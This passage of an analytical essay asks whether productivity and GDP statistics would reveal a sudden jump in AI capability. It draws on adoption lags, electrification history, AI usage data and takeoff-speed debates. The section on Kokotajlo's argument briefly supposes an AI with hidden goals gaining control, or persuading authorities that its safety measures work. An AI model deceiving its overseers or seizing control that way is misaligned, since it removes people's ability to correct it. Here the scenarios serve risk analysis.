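| 3 | 45% | 19% | 100% | 57% |
| 5 | 63% | 43% | 100% | 97% |
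| 10 | 86% | 79% | 100% | 100% |

With a five-year lag, the sudden and gradual histories never differ by more than 26 percentage points, and by year ten they reach 86% and 79%. With a six-month lag, they differ by 69 points after one year, so anyone looking at the data could tell them apart.

A long lag can also push a jump below AI Impacts' threshold of ten years of progress at once. Suppose AI's value has been growing steadily, and an advance then brings 50 years' worth of progress in a day. One year later, measured value is 43 years ahead of its trend if the lag is six months, but only nine years ahead if the lag is five years.

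The jump still leaves a trace in the growth rate. With a five-year lag, measured value starts rising by 20% of the total gain per year on the day of the jump, compared with 4% after the first of the five steps. In principle, a researcher could work backward from this:

capability = measured value + L × yearly growth in measured value

One year after the jump, measured value is 18% of the total and growing by 16.4 percentage points a year, so the formula gives 18 + 5 × 16.4 = 100%. However, the formula multiplies any error in the growth figure by five, and it requires knowing the lag. A researcher who assumed a lag of three years instead of five would recover only two thirds of the jump.

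Real adoption often starts more slowly than the model assumes. If a company must buy a system and then reorganize its work, and each stage takes two and a half years on average, the average total lag is still five years, but only 6% of the value appears within the first year.

### Why factories were slow to benefit from electricity

"The Dynamo and the Computer", a 1990 essay by the economic historian Paul David, gives the best-known account of such a delay. Economists at the time were puzzled that productivity growth remained slow even though computers had spread widely. David pointed out that electricity had followed a similar path. The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but around 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. The large gains in manufacturing productivity came in the 1920s, when electric motors supplied more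 than half of that power.

In a steam-powered factory, one big engine turned long shafts that ran through the building, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. At first, many owners replaced the engine with one big electric motor and kept everything else. That saved some power but left the work unchanged. The larger gains came after owners gave machines their own motors. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work instead of along a shaft, use lighter single-story buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the others. These changes were easiest to make in a new factory, so an owner whose steam-powered plant still ran well had good reason to wait.

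Adoption lag accounts for only part of the 40 years between the first power stations and the productivity gains, because electricity also became much cheaper and motors improved in that time. A researcher who treated electrification as a single jump in 1882 would mistake the effects of these later advances for slow adoption of the first one. Similarly, a company that starts using AI in 2026 may be responding to a 2026 model rather than adopting a 2023 model late.

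Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) retell David's account in *The Shift to Agentic AI* and suggest that AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks instead of only answering questions, could spread faster. A company can try a new way of working with software without rebuilding a plant, and if the experiment fails, it has lost some staff time. This is a good reason to expect shorter lags, but some of the necessary changes take time and money. Companies have to give AI access to their files, decide who checks its work, and settle who is responsible when it makes a mistake.

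### When measured productivity falls first

Reorganization can even make a better technology appear to reduce productivity for a while. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve in a 2021 paper of that name. Companies that adopt a technology with many uses spend heavily on intangible investments such as training, new procedures and reorganized data, which national statistics mostly don't count as output. Measured productivity is therefore too low while companies are making these investments and too high later, when they benefit from assets that the statistics never recorded as an input.

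Suppose a firm's 100 employees produce $10 million of goods a year. The firm buys AI, and ten of the employees spend the first year rewriting its procedures. Sales fall to $9 million with the same staff, so measured productivity drops by 10%, although the firm has also produced new procedures worth perhaps $1 million. The next year, the ten employees return to their normal work and sales reach $12 million. Measured productivity rises by a third, but some of that gain is a return on the previous year's work.

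The effect was large for earlier computing. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues estimated that the level of US productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figure after counting the intangible investments that accompanied computer hardware and software.

In the lag model, a jump in capability can never reduce measured value, so the model underestimates how long productivity statistics would take to show one. But an AI developer's revenue can rise while its customers' productivity declines, because they pay for their subscriptions in the same year that their output falls.

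### From invention to use

In the 2010 paper "An Exploration of Technology Diffusion", Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn estimated adoption lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. The lags varied widely between countries and were shorter for newer technologies. Steam and motor ships took more than a century on average, while personal computers and the internet took less than 20 years. Comin and Hobijn attributed at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries to differences in adoption.

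If 45 years were the average lag for AI, 2% of a jump's value would appear after one year and 11% after five. But Comin and Hobijn's lag is the time until a technology arrives in a country, not until the average person there uses it. They inferred it from the shape of the technology's later spread. A country can get its first telephone early and still have few telephones decades later. In a later paper, Comin and Martí Mestieri found that arrival lags in rich and poor countries had converged over two centuries, while the difference in how intensively they used the technologies had grown.

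Anyone with an internet connection can access a new AI model on the day of its release, unless the developer or a government blocks it. Most of the lag in AI adoption therefore comes after models become available.

### How fast is AI spreading?

Stanford HAI reports that about 53% of people adopted generative AI in its first three years on the mass market, faster than they adopted personal computers or the internet. It also ranks the United States 24th in adoption, at 28.3%. The two figures probably come from different measures, because an overall rate of 53% would be hard to reach if only 23 countries were above 28.3%.

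Far fewer people pay for AI. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) used card transactions by 174 million American consumers and found that about 2.9% were paying for at least one major service in April 2026. Nearly all of them had basic plans costing $30 a month or less.

The estimated lag depends heavily on the adoption figure used. If everyone eventually adopts and the exponential model holds, reaching 53% in three years implies an average lag of four years, and reaching 28.3% implies nine. Reaching 2.9% in a little over three years implies more than a century. The last result is absurd as a forecast, since many people will never need a paid plan, but it shows why an adoption rate is hard to interpret without knowing what people have adopted.

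Surveys of organizations have the same problem. Stanford HAI reports that 88% of surveyed organizations used AI in 2025, and 70% used generative AI in at least one part of the business, but AI agent use was below 10% in nearly every business function. A company that summarizes its meetings with a chatbot counts the same in the first two figures as one that has rebuilt its accounting around AI. Those two figures are also too close to 100% to rise much when a better model appears, while the agent figure could still rise a lot.

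Data from inside the products are more detailed. Johnston and colleagues studied Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and other computer work, whose weekly users grew more than fivefold between January and June 2026. In June, among users of Codex or ChatGPT with accounts through their organization, 17.3% had used Codex in the past four weeks, but it produced 63.3% of the group's text and code, measured in tokens. Among users with individual accounts, less than 1% used Codex, but it produced 16.5% of the tokens.

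The same data can make a profession look like an early or a late adopter, depending on whether usage is averaged across people or pooled. The average engineer at these organizations generated 26.8% of their tokens with Codex, but engineers as a group generated 88.3% with it, because a minority used it very heavily. For legal staff, the figures were 1.9% and 17.6%.

Tokens are not a good measure of value either. An agent may read files, write code, test it and start again to complete a task that a chatbot would answer in a paragraph. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* makes this point to explain why agents' share of tokens has grown so quickly among its enterprise customers. It also reports a widening gap between typical companies and the top 10% by tokens generated per user. An average across all companies could therefore rise because of growth at a few leading companies, while the rest hardly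 change how they work.

People who already pay for AI respond to new models much faster than the general public. Egan and colleagues found that switching between services rises around major releases, and that each major provider keeps only 20% to 45% of its paying customers for a full year. The lag model assumes that adoption only increases, so it doesn't describe a market with this much customer turnover.

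### Do benchmark gains predict use?

Business users also shifted toward stronger models during 2026. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) examines requests to the company's large reasoning models, which customers typically use for harder problems. The study covers the releases of GPT-5.5 in April, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 in September. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026), weekly requests to these models per active business user grew 3.5-fold between April 20 and November 22, while all requests per user grew only 1.4-fold, so the large models' share of requests grew about 2.5-fold.

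Existing customers can change models without installing anything, so they lag much less than a company buying its first AI system. But the rise has several causes: the models improved, users learned what the models were good for, and OpenAI could change which models its products offered by default. A lag estimated from the rise would be correct only if the models had stayed the same.

The researchers also compared GPT-5.6's improvement on GDPval, the benchmark of professional tasks, with the growth in the large models' share of usage across 19 kinds of business department. The correlation was 0.34, so the share tended to grow proportionally more in departments where the model had improved more.

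A correlation of 0.34 means that differences in benchmark gains account for about 12% of the variation in usage growth between departments. With only 19 departments, the estimate is uncertain. If they were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation would run from about −0.14 to 0.69, and a correlation at least this far from zero would occur about 15% of the time even if there were no true relationship. The result is mild evidence that GDPval measures something customers notice.

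The correlation between departments is not evidence about the size of an overall jump. If GPT-5.6 had suddenly become twice as useful to every department, usage might have doubled everywhere without changing the correlation. The correlation also doesn't show how long the lag was, because a department with low growth might have adopted the model a month later or never. The study measures growth proportionally, so a department going from 2% to 4% counts as growing more than one going from 40% to 60%. It also counts requests, which may replace a colleague's work, add to it or correct an earlier bad answer.

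OpenAI's researchers themselves conclude that benchmarks may help forecast usage but leave out many of the factors that influence it.

### Inside the AI companies

AI developers have fewer reasons to delay adoption than most of their customers. Their staff know the models well and can often use them before release. OpenAI's staff also face no limits on how much AI they use. By June 2026, Codex accounted for 99.8% of the tokens they generated with Codex and ChatGPT.

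Adoption at OpenAI was very fast once it began. In January 2026, Codex already accounted for more than half of engineers' AI use, while legal and recruiting staff barely used it. Codex's share of AI use in departments like these reached about 20% in early April and about 75% a month later. In the exponential model, the rise from 20% to 75% implies an average lag of less than a month.

The rise also came during a company-wide effort to adopt Codex, with training sessions and regular feedback, and while the tools themselves were improving, so it was not a jump in capability. Someone who saw only the legal department's usage figures might conclude that AI suddenly learned legal work in April. When lags are short, usage follows ability more closely, but it also responds faster to management decisions.

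Johnston and colleagues observe that OpenAI's customers used AI in mid-2026 much as OpenAI itself had in the second half of 2025, a lag of roughly six months to a year. The comparison probably understates the lag in the wider economy, because it includes only organizations that already buy AI from OpenAI. It does show that people with access to the same models can use them very differently. More than a quarter of OpenAI's employees ran at least five agents at once at some point in a week, while about two thirds of users in other organizations never ran more than one at once.

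People have also handed over larger tasks. An AI classifier estimated that the share of individual Codex users who made at least one request that would have taken an experienced person eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. Johnston and colleagues attribute such changes both to better models and to users' growing experience, but the figures don't show how much each contributed. The figures also count requests whether or not the resulting work was usable.

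The amount of text and code grew even faster. Between November 2025 and June 2026, monthly output rose 13-fold for the median OpenAI employee in a legal role and more than 50-fold for the median researcher. The increase in legal output does not mean that legal staff got 13 times as much done.

Anthropic has published an estimate closer to the automated share, the part of the work that AI does in practice. In September 2026, it estimated that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate uses ratings by Anthropic's own models. It can include work done with models that customers couldn't yet buy, so it can reflect advances that don't show up in revenue.

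With a lag of only weeks or months, a rise of 25 points in half a year is probably due in large part to better models. But two readings don't show whether the rise was steady or happened mostly in one month. Part of the rise may also have come from researchers trusting Claude with decisions it could already have made in February. AI research is also unusual work, done by people who are better than almost anyone at using AI, so the same models would probably lead a much smaller share of the work at a bank or a hospital.

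### Are clients still hiring freelancers?

Usage data show that people use AI, but labor substitution also requires that someone stop paying a person for the same work. Freelance marketplaces are a good place to look for substitution because clients hire by the project and can stop without laying anyone off. *Work at the Frontier*, a study OpenAI published with Upwork on November 10, 2026, found that clients were combining tasks in new ways and asking for AI in more kinds of work.

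AI-related projects were also larger. Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) reports that fixed-price AI-related postings had budgets about 52% higher than other postings in the same subcategory and month. AI-related hourly contracts involved about 41% more hours in the first 90 days, but their posted hourly rates were only 1.5% higher. Clients thus seem to have bought more work for these projects at nearly the same hourly rate.

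These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that AI had already made freelancers unnecessary, but they don't rule out substitution, because a client who has AI do a whole project never posts it. Suppose a client used to post ten small jobs at $100 and two large ones at $500, and AI takes over the small ones. The average budget rises from $167 to $500, while freelancers' total income from this client falls from $2,000 to $1,000. A better test would track total spending and hours for work that AI can do and compare them with the totals for similar work that it can't.

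The study's data on prices and hours end in April 2026. The best score on the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI on complete freelance projects, was then only a few percent, so there was little reason to expect clients to replace freelancers on whole projects. The best score reached 41.3% in November. If clients responded within months, the effect would appear in data from late 2026 or 2027.

### Value at full adoption

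One proposed correction for adoption lags is to count the value AI would have if people used it wherever that was profitable. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy defines transformative AI as software that, under this condition, would make the world economy grow about ten times as fast.

In the lag model, this amounts to setting the adopted fraction to 100%, so a jump appears in full on the day it happens. In the earlier tax example, AI cuts the cost of a return from $150 to $15. If it does 100,000 of the country's million returns in the first year, the actual saving is $13.5 million. The saving at full adoption is $135 million, regardless of how many offices have bought the software.

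But nobody can observe an economy in which everyone has adopted AI. Extrapolating from the savings of early adopters would probably overstate the total, because the offices with the most to gain are likely to adopt first. If AI saved only $60 on each of the remaining 900,000 returns because they were messier, the total would be $67.5 million, half the extrapolated figure. Offering the software to randomly chosen offices and paying their setup costs would give a better estimate, but developers may release a better model before the trial ends.

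Full adoption would also change the prices used to calculate its value. If tax preparers responded to AI by charging $60 a return, the saving from using AI would shrink from $135 to $45, even though AI was no worse. Computing might become more expensive if everyone wanted it at once. A measure of capability therefore needs to hold wages and computing prices at base-year levels, as Tom Davidson does with wages in his automatable share. The result describes an economy that could not exist, but it changes only when AI gets better or cheaper to run.

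A technology's value is harder to estimate when much of it depends on reorganizing work, as it did with electrification. An economist in 1890 who estimated the value of electric motors in every factory where they were profitable would probably have counted the savings from replacing steam engines, but the greater value came from factory layouts that few people had yet imagined. An estimate for AI that assumes workplaces stay as they are is testable but too low, while one that includes future ways of organizing work is largely a guess. Davidson's one-year limit for adapting to AI is a compromise between the two.

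## Would economic growth reveal a jump in AI capability?

Economic growth would clearly reveal a jump in AI capability only if the new AI could cheaply do nearly every kind of work and people soon used it widely. Even an enormous advance could leave world growth close to its usual 3% a year if it were confined to some kinds of work.

### Four years before one

Researchers who study AI risk use "takeoff" to mean AI's shift from having little influence on the world to having overwhelming influence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries and fast if it took minutes to days. AI Impacts points out that it is usually unclear what has to happen for a takeoff to have occurred.

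Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a more precise test in his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds". His test counts takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output must grow about 19% a year to double in four years, whereas at 3% a year it takes more than 23 years.

Suppose annual growth has long been 3% and then doubles every year, to 6, 12, 24, 48 and 96%. Output more than doubles over the four years ending with the 48% year, so takeoff is slow. If growth instead quadruples every year, to 12, 48 and 192%, output rises by only 76% over the four years ending with the 48% year and then almost triples the next year, so takeoff is fast.

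Christiano chose output as his measure because faster growth is a simple consequence of very powerful AI, and he considered it a good indicator of other effects, including military advantage. He expected somewhat weaker AI to come first and to raise growth to perhaps 50% a year, probably years before AI that could raise it to 100%. His reasons were that a worse version of a technology is easier to build and that a slightly worse AI would have almost as large an impact.

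The second premise is the controversial one. Chimpanzees have brains much like ours but no comparable economy, so a slightly worse AI might be nearly useless. Christiano replies that evolution did not select chimpanzees for economic usefulness, whereas developers will try to make every generation of AI useful.

Even if he is right about that, the test can give a surprising result, because AI starts as a small part of the economy. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* argues that AI could grow steadily for years without much effect on total output until shortly before it transforms the economy. In a hypothetical example, AI starts at 0.2% of world output, and everything else grows by 3% a year.

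| Year | World growth if AI's output triples every year | World growth if AI's output quadruples every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 4% |
| 2 | 4% | 5% |
| 3 | 6% | 12% |
| 4 | 12% | 34% |
| 5 | 28% | 96% |
| 6 | 61% | 193% |
| 7 | 111% | 262% |

AI's output grows at a constant rate in both columns, but by Christiano's test, takeoff counts as slow in the first and fast in the second. The test therefore measures how quickly the whole economy accelerates, and it can give a fast result without a jump in AI.

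### Power before growth

In the December 2020 essay *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at the nonprofit Center on Long-Term Risk, argued that economic growth may respond too late to be a useful measure. He wanted to forecast the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI.

Advances in AI would cause both the point of no return and faster economic growth, but the two may result from different abilities and follow them after different delays. Anyone who expects the two to coincide has to show that both the abilities and the delays are similar. Kokotajlo compares predicting AI from growth to predicting fossil fuel use from global temperatures, because both infer a cause from a later effect.

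He gives several reasons why growth might come second. AI has to be cheaper than people before it can replace them across the economy, but a single AI that costs a million dollars a day might be able to guide a political faction. Growth takes time because new products require factories and customers, whereas conquest can be fast. Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. Rival governments might keep their best AI secret. An AI with harmful goals might not need to conquer anything if it could persuade the authorities that its safety measures worked.

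Regulation could prevent a jump in AI capability from raising economic growth. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* raises the possibility that governments will keep AI from changing industries such as housing and medicine. Growth could then stay low even if AI could design better buildings and drugs.

Kokotajlo uses European colonialism as a historical example. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans. The Industrial Revolution began around 1760, and world growth didn't rise much until about 1850. So it was fairly clear who would dominate the world long before growth statistics would have shown a major change, had anyone kept them.

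He also describes two scenarios in which economic growth doesn't reflect takeoff speed. He defines a slow takeoff by criteria other than output, namely whether the period before the point of no return includes small failures to learn from, varied AI systems, widespread concern, several competing projects and rapid change in the world.

In the first scenario, AI improves gradually and many people are alarmed, but new technology takes years to spread. An AI with hidden goals gains control before the earlier inventions have affected economic growth. Research then accelerates so much that growth goes from 3% to 300% a year without pausing at 30%. This takeoff is slow by Kokotajlo's definition but fast by Christiano's.

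In the second scenario, a government takes over the country's major computing centers and suddenly builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI neutralizes its opponents, but it is too expensive to transform the economy right away. Output doubles over four years before it doubles in one year, so this counts as a slow takeoff under Christiano's test, even though the decisive advance was sudden.

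### How Christiano's side replied

Critics of the colonial example argue that growth had already accelerated by 1700. Britain's population had grown by about 0.14% a year for centuries. At that rate, a population would have grown more than 4,000-fold between 5000 BC and AD 1000, while common estimates of actual growth are closer to 50-fold. Kokotajlo answered that the point of no return had already passed by 1700. But he accepted that output in the leading countries is a better measure than world output, and that the example supports him less than he had thought.

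Kokotajlo reports Christiano's more general reply in a later review of his own essay, posted under the LessWrong version, *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. Christiano expects AI products to have much shorter development cycles than earlier products, so companies could deploy one generation and speed up growth before a much better one exists. Kokotajlo found this helpful but still expected most of the risk to come from scenarios in which the point of no return comes before growth speeds up.

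Evidence since then supports parts of both positions. OpenAI's legal and recruiting staff adopted its Codex agent within months, which fits Christiano's expectation of short cycles, at least for software. But Anthropic initially restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, so an AI can become important to security before most customers can buy it. The possibility of such a gap is enough for Kokotajlo to show that growth is an unreliable signal, but he would also have to show that the gap will be long to establish that growth will come too late.

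### Cheap goods count for less

Growth figures have another weakness, which would remain even if everyone adopted AI immediately. Real GDP is meant to measure the quantity of goods and services produced, adjusted for inflation. Statisticians weight different goods, such as apples and computers, by price to add them up, and the result depends on which year's prices they use.

John Wentworth's 2021 essay *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* illustrates the problem using an imaginary economy that produces only apples and brass. At first, people buy three units of each, at $1 a unit. A new technique then cuts the price of brass to 10 cents, and people buy 15 units of brass and the same three of apples. At the old prices, output rises from $6 to $18, a factor of 3. At the new prices, it rises from $3.30 to $4.50, a factor of only 1.36.

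Wentworth concludes that growth calculated at recent prices mostly reflects the goods that technology has changed least. By his figures, US real GDP has grown about sixfold since 1960, while the price of a transistor has fallen by a factor of perhaps a trillion. He argues that the growth curve would still look smooth after a massive jump in AI, because whatever AI hadn't made cheap would dominate the calculation.

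This conclusion is too strong for the official US figures. Since 1996, the US has compared each year with the one before using the prices of both years, a method called chaining. The formula takes the geometric mean of the growth factors calculated at each year's prices, so brass would multiply measured output by √(3 × 1.36), or about 2.02. The change would be obvious because measured output would double in a year.

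Chaining does hide later advances. Suppose the discovery repeats every year, and each time the price of brass falls tenfold and people buy five times as much.

| Advance in brass | Growth at the earlier year's prices | Growth at the later year's prices | Chained growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 200% | 36% | 102% |
| Second | 133% | 19% | 67% |
| Third | 80% | 10% | 41% |
| Fourth | 44% | 5% | 23% |

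The technical advance is the same each time, but its effect on growth shrinks because people spend a smaller share of their money on brass. The effect also depends on how much more brass people buy. If they had kept buying three units, real GDP wouldn't have risen until the brass makers who were no longer needed produced something else.

Wentworth's critics reply that a low weight is often correct. One comment on *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* uses the example of wine made in 2058. Nobody can buy it at any price before then, and afterward it may cost a few dollars, but this infinite fall in price is not a revolution. Prices are a reasonable guide, over short periods, to how much people value a little more of each good, but a poor guide to the value of a large change. Another commenter imagines a cheap pill that adds 30 healthy years to everyone's life but lowers GDP by putting much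 of the health care industry out of business.

Wentworth suggests that measuring output at 1960 prices better shows how strange today's world would look to someone from 1960. Philip Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, rejects using a fixed base year. If someone turned the oceans into orange juice, output at last year's prices would rise enormously, but people would have little use for that much juice. Base-year weights are safer in an index of automatable tasks, because each task counts only once, however cheaply AI can do it.

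### A small share of a small saving

Economists often estimate AI's effect on output with a theorem that Charles Hulten published in 1978. In its simplest form, for small changes,

gain in output ≈ share of total costs × proportional cost saving

If AI saves 30% on tasks that account for 5% of output, the gain is 0.05 × 0.30 = 1.5%. Of every $100 the economy spends on production, $5 goes to those tasks, and AI frees $1.50 worth of labor and equipment to make other things.

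A jump in AI capability would be hard to see in growth statistics. Even if it happened overnight, with an average adoption lag of five years it would add less than 0.3 percentage points to growth in the first year. An ordinary change in oil prices or interest rates could easily hide an effect of that size.

The economist Daron Acemoglu used this method in his 2024 paper *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. He estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labor and capital, by no more than 0.66% over ten years. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) attributes the low figure partly to his assumption that companies could profitably automate only a limited share of tasks. Most of the evidence on savings came from easy tasks, and Acemoglu expected smaller savings on harder ones.

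Acemoglu's estimate is now mainly of historical interest, because AI has become much better at professional work since 2024. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) updated the calculation with experiments on consulting, data analysis and management tasks. In these experiments, each year of progress in AI models reduced the time people needed for a task by 8%. The paper projects an average productivity boost of 175% on affected tasks over the decade, and a gain of about 20% for the whole economy, which is 30 times his figure.

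The 20% figure is probably too high given its assumptions. Dividing it by the 175% increase in productivity implies that the affected tasks make up about 11% of output. But a worker who becomes 2.75 times as productive reduces the cost of each task by 64%, not 175%. A 64% saving on 11% of output gives a gain of about 7%. The true gain would be larger if people bought much more of what became cheaper, which Hulten's approximation leaves out.

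Even a 20% gain over ten years would add less than two percentage points a year to growth, far from the 19% a year needed to double output in four years. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that estimates of this kind leave out the most important possibility, that AI speeds up research. Faster research could raise growth year after year, whereas a cost saving raises output once.

### The tasks that remain

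Partial automation has a second limit, called Baumol's cost disease after the economist William Baumol. People tend to spend a growing share of their money on whatever is hardest to improve. For example, a string quartet takes as many musicians and minutes to play as it did two centuries ago, while manufacturing has become far more productive. Musicians' pay has had to rise along with other wages, so concerts have become expensive relative to manufactured goods.

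The effect is strongest when people need goods or tasks in fixed proportions. If AI takes over tasks that account for a share s of costs and makes them A times cheaper, then

output = previous output ÷ (1 − s + s ÷ A)

| Share of costs AI takes over | Output if those tasks become 10 times cheaper | Output if they become 1,000 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 times as much | 1.05 times as much |
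| 20% | 1.22 times | 1.25 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.9 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 91 times |

When AI does half the work, a further hundredfold fall in its costs raises output by only 10%, so a major technical advance would barely affect growth. But if AI masters most of the remaining tasks, and its share of the work rises from 90% to 99% at the lower cost, output grows about ninefold. A surge in growth could therefore follow a modest technical step that happened to remove a bottleneck.

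This is why many economists think explosive growth requires full automation. According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti find that automation causes explosive growth only if it removes every "weak link" in production. The paper argues that the last weak link will be checking AI's work, and that even if essential human oversight were only 1% of the work, it would prevent a singularity, in which growth accelerates without limit. In the fixed-proportions model, however, output could still rise up to a hundredfold with that 1% remaining.

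The speed of automation matters as well as its extent. If AI made half of all work nearly free within four years, output would double in that time and meet the first part of Christiano's test. Growth would then fall back to its earlier rate unless AI took over more work. *Bridging Distant Ideas* also describes a 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues in which fast enough automation could lead to a singularity despite bottlenecks. Tadepalli explains that bottlenecks also apply to AI research, where growth slows if people remain essential to some of the work.

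### Could everything be automated without faster growth?

Trammell argues that measured growth could stay low even if AI and robots did all the work. Statisticians calculate real growth as

growth = Σ σᵢgᵢ

where gᵢ is the growth in the quantity of good i and σᵢ is its share of spending. Suppose people have only food, whose quantity grows by 5% a year, so the economy grows by 5%. Someone then invents the string quartet, whose quantity grows by only 1% a year. As people get their fill of food, they spend more of their money on music, and growth falls toward 1%. People are better off than they would have been without music, but real GDP eventually falls behind what it would have been.

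Baumol's argument is about goods that resist automation, but Trammell's argument holds even if every good eventually becomes abundant, because people can keep moving their spending to newer goods that are still scarce. For example, anyone can now read the *Canterbury Tales* online for free, but readers still spend money on new books.

GDP has been a useful measure in the past because, at any given time, richer countries generally have more of the available goods, and most countries have gained both technology and output over the decades. Trammell accepts these correlations, but they don't show that, of two possible futures, the one with more advanced technology will have faster measured growth.

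He still thinks growth could become very fast. If robots can make everything, including more robots, and people reinvest a constant share of the output, growth depends on how fast robots can reproduce. He notes that some octopuses can multiply 250,000-fold in a year, so the limit on growth may be extremely high. But he sees about a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches, historical artifacts or "the human touch", permanently holds growth below ten times today's rate. Adding the chance that growth stays low after full automation, he puts the odds that it never exceeds ten times today's rate at about one half.

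Ten times today's economic growth rate is roughly 30% a year. At that rate, output doubles in less than three years but never within one, so Christiano's test would classify the takeoff as slow no matter how suddenly AI had improved.

Trammell recommends different measures for different questions, such as energy use for how quickly civilization consumes its resources. For living standards, Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, use the value of a statistical life, which they infer from the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs:

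growth in lifetime well-being = growth in the value of a statistical life + discount rate − interest rate

The discount rate is how much less people value well-being for each year they have to wait for it. For the United States from 1940 to 2024, the formula gives well-being growth of 6.0 + 1.0 − 4.7 = 2.3% a year, or a roughly sevenfold rise, compared with about a twofold rise from a standard calculation based on consumption. The result is sensitive to the interest rate. It also includes well-being from every source, so it can't isolate AI's contribution.

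### What faster growth would prove

World growth of 19% a year for four years would be strong evidence that AI had taken over a large share of human work. Even the fastest-growing East Asian economies sustained only about 10%, and they were catching up with technology that already existed elsewhere. Kokotajlo argues that few other inventions seem likely to speed up the world economy so much in the near future. Such growth would also show that AI was cheap enough to use and that people had found ways around the main bottlenecks.

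A large rise in economic growth would not show when AI gained the necessary abilities or whether it gained them suddenly, because several years of gradual progress could produce the same growth once the last bottleneck disappeared. A smaller rise, say from 3% to 4%, would be even weaker evidence, because a recovery from a recession or a boom in data center construction could cause it.

The absence of faster growth is good evidence that people don't yet use cheap AI for nearly all work, including physical work. Since Christiano proposed his test, world output has not come close to doubling within any four-year period. But AI capability could still have jumped in mathematics, hacking or AI research, which account for a small share of spending, or in a model that its developer keeps private.

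Researchers need a more specific measure than GDP to detect a change in one kind of work. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* discusses which statistics would have shown computers replacing typists, since GDP did not. Comparing the number of employed typists with the number of pages offices produced would have shown it directly.

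## When a technology jumped on technical measures, did economic measures follow?

Economic measures have followed some technical jumps years late and missed other advances. The first atomic bombs released thousands of times more energy per kilogram than any earlier explosive, but that energy was no cheaper. Price indexes recorded almost none of the enormous fall in the cost of artificial light. In 2026, AI helped settle more famous mathematical problems in six months than mathematicians had in the previous 34 years, but the proofs have earned almost no money.

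### Energy per kilogram and energy per dollar

Engineers rate an explosive by how many kilograms of TNT would match one kilogram of it. In 1940, nobody had made an explosive twice as powerful as TNT, according to Grace's *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (2015). By 1945 the best explosive was 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, and by 1960 the best was 5 million times as powerful.

AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that Fat Man, the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki, was about 7,000 years ahead of the exponential trend in explosives since gunpowder. It was more than 3,000 years ahead of a linear trend, or of an exponential one that leaves out gunpowder. The comparison slightly understates the advance because it uses the weight of the whole atomic bomb but only the weight of the explosive in conventional ones.

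The cost figures that AI Impacts collected, in roughly 2014 dollars, show no such jump.

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,400 |
| Atomic bombs up to 1946, cost of building one more | $16,800 |
| Atomic bombs up to 1946, average including development | $111,000 |
| 3,000 US nuclear weapons planned in 2013 | $400 |

Once the factories existed, energy from another atomic bomb cost about 1.6 times as much as energy from TNT. With the cost of the Manhattan Project included, it cost more than ten times as much. The large saving appears only in the last row, nearly 70 years later.

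These figures are weak evidence. The $16,800 comes from an anecdote in which an admiral asked Fat Man's pilot what the bomb cost, and the pilot guessed about $25 million. The prices of TNT and ammonium nitrate come from a congressional hearing and cover only the chemicals, not a finished bomb. The $400 is based on the assumption that all 3,000 planned weapons would be new and have a yield of 50 kilotons, although some may be refurbished. AI Impacts also has too few early prices to establish a trend, so it doesn't calculate a jump in cost-effectiveness.

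The two measures would differ greatly even if the estimates contained large errors. If a finished conventional bomb cost ten times as much as the TNT in it, energy from another atomic bomb would have been about six times cheaper than energy from conventional bombs, while energy per kilogram rose 4,500-fold.

One explanation is that people search hard for improvements in whatever they care about most, and usually find many small ones. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that this keeps progress in cost-effectiveness smooth, while energy per kilogram can jump because it matters less to buyers. The US government also didn't wait for atomic bombs to become cheap. It spent about $20 billion in 2014 dollars to get them once they seemed feasible, a few years after most physicists had thought them impossible. This fits Grace's argument that buyers who expect a large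 payoff will pay for an advance while it is still expensive.

Energy per dollar also doesn't measure everything a military wants. One plane carried Fat Man, but carrying the same energy in TNT would have taken about 2,000 of the largest American bombers. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* compares the cost per person killed. Including development, the atomic bombs made during the war cost about as much per death as firebombing cities. By 1950, when the United States had more than 100 atomic bombs, they cost about a tenth as much per death. This estimate is also rough, because it takes the cost of firebombing from one thesis and assumes about 100,000 deaths per atomic bomb.

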